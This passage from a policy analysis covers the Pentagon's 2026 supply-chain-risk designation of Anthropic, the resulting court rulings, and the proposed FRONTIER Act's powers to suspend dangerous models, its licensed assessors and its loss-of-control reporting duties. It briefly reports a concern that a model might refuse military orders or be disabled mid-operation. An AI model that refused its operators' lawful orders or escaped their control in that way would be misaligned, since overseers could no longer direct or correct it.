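Judge Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its speech, and had given the company no chance to respond before penalizing it. She also held that Hegseth had no legal power to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memo, written after the announcements of 27 February. In it, an official warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. The government later dropped that claim because Anthropic cannot reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The day after the formal designation, the same official emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

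Her ruling blocks the wider bans. It does not make the Pentagon buy Claude, since a government department is free to choose its suppliers.

The Washington court applied the broader statute. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that training restrictions into Claude counts as "manipulating" the product, whatever Anthropic's motives. The majority had no reason to doubt that Anthropic meant well. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes her warning that contractors must now agree to the secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat". She thought Congress was worried about sabotage by foreign enemies, not about an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product.

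For now, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in defence work. The ruling does not bar Claude from the rest of the government (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the three judges had overlooked evidence of retaliation (NDTV Profit, *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

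Delay in the case favours the Pentagon. In April the Washington court refused to suspend the designation, weighing one company's financial losses against military decisions during an active conflict, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that contractors that rely on Claude risk breaching their own government contracts unless Anthropic wins. Many may therefore switch to another model well before a final ruling.

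A developer can prohibit a use of its model by contract, or it can train the model to refuse. Training is usually more dependable because it does not rely on the customer's honesty. Anthropic's two limits were only contract terms. It could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, and had no technical means of enforcing the limits. Yet the majority treated Anthropic's willingness to train restrictions into its models as a reason to exclude it. A developer that wants defence contracts now has some reason to write its safety commitments into contracts instead of training them into its models, even though contract terms are easier for a customer to ignore.

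The Pentagon has a serious argument that an army cannot depend on a tool that may refuse an order in the middle of a battle. A senior official said Anthropic's leaders had told him that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic's critics also think that elected leaders and the law, not a company's executives, should decide how the country fights. These are good reasons to buy from another supplier, but poor reasons to forbid a maker of aircraft parts to use Claude for its payroll. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers to choose from, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department switch.

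An elected government has a better claim to speak for the public than a developer's board or trustees, but in this case it used its power to weaken a safety commitment. Anthropic could resist because the Pentagon was a small customer and a judge blocked the wider bans within weeks. A developer that depended on government contracts would have found it much harder to resist. Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, so no court has decided whether that law can force a company to supply a model without its safety limits.

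### What the FRONTIER Act would change

The main bill in Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would give the executive an explicit power to stop a dangerous model and rule out some of the improvised methods. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the bill in the summer of 2026 and worked on it with Lori Trahan, a Democrat.

Under section 8, the secretary of commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophe on the same scale as California's SB 53. The process has several steps:

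1. The secretary issues a provisional order, based on a preliminary judgment. Normally the developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, but the secretary can skip this if the danger is too urgent.
2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary must decide the matter within 30 days of the request. The secretary has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
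3. The provisional order expires after 45 days at most. To continue the restriction, the secretary must make a written finding and issue a final order, which lasts 90 days and is renewable on a new finding.
4. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington. The judge may overturn it only if it is arbitrary or unlawful.

Each violation of an order would carry a fine of up to $10 million a day. Anthropic earned about $90 million a day in the first half of 2026, so a single fine might not stop a company that size. But a court would have to order compliance once the government proved a violation, and anyone who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to 10 years.

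The bill only partly meets the demand for judicial review. No court could review a provisional order until a final one followed, unless the developer claimed that the law itself was unconstitutional. The secretary could therefore block a release for six weeks and let the order lapse without a judge considering the reasons. GPT-5.6's delay, by comparison, lasted less than two weeks. Anthropic's winning argument in California, that officials were punishing it for its opinions, would apparently also have to wait for a final order. The secretary would have to publish final orders, but would only have to send provisional ones to congressional committees within three days.

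However, section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. If the government had used export controls in June because it feared a catastrophic cyberattack, the bill would have made that action unenforceable. Officials could still try to justify the controls on another ground, such as keeping technology from a foreign army. The bill would not have prevented the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic, which were based on supply chain risk.

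The secretary would also have better evidence. The largest developers would have to hire an assessor licensed by the Commerce Department, open their records and systems to it, and receive a report at least every six months. The assessor would judge whether the developer's precautions were adequate, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. This goes further than SB 53, which holds a developer only to its own framework. An assessor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the secretary. The developer would have to explain how it plans to correct lesser weaknesses, but the bill sets no penalty for failing to correct them.

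Developers would have to report any loss of control of a frontier model within 72 hours, even if nobody was hurt. That would have covered the attack on Hugging Face, which fell outside California's law. A developer that broke a reporting duty or its own framework could be fined up to $1 million, the same maximum as in SB 53, but each day would count as a separate violation, and the government could also ask for an injunction.

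### Which state laws would survive

In exchange, section 9 would stop states from imposing their own duties on developers for disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits, and incident reports. That would override most of SB 53 and the similar laws in New York and Illinois. State attorneys general could opt in to receive federal reports and sue under the federal rules, but a federal lawsuit over the same violations would pause their suits.

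States would keep general laws that do not single out AI developers, so California could continue its unfair competition and nuisance case against OpenAI. The charity law behind OpenAI's 2025 agreements should survive for the same reason. States could still protect children and set rules for their own purchases of AI. SB 53's whistleblower protection falls outside the three areas and would probably survive too, which matters because the federal bill contains none.

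Anthropic had been circulating a different bill in Congress, and Politico published the draft in October 2026. According to The Next Web, the draft would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and it would not require evaluators to have a licence. The draft would also override some state laws. After safety advocates objected, Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it.

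The two bills differ most in who has to act first. Under the FRONTIER Act, the model becomes unavailable and the developer can contest that afterwards, while under Anthropic's draft the model stays available until the government persuades a judge to block it. Anthropic has good reason to want a judge involved early, after a year in which officials pulled its newest products from sale and a court found that they had punished it for its opinions. It would also benefit commercially if its models were harder to block.

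Going to court first need not be slow, because judges can issue emergency orders within a day or two. But the government would have difficulty proving its case, because most of the evidence about a new model is on the developer's computers. A court-first rule would work much better if licensed assessors were already inside the company, as the FRONTIER Act would require. That bill had not become law by early December 2026, and if it isn't enacted before the current Congress ends in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.
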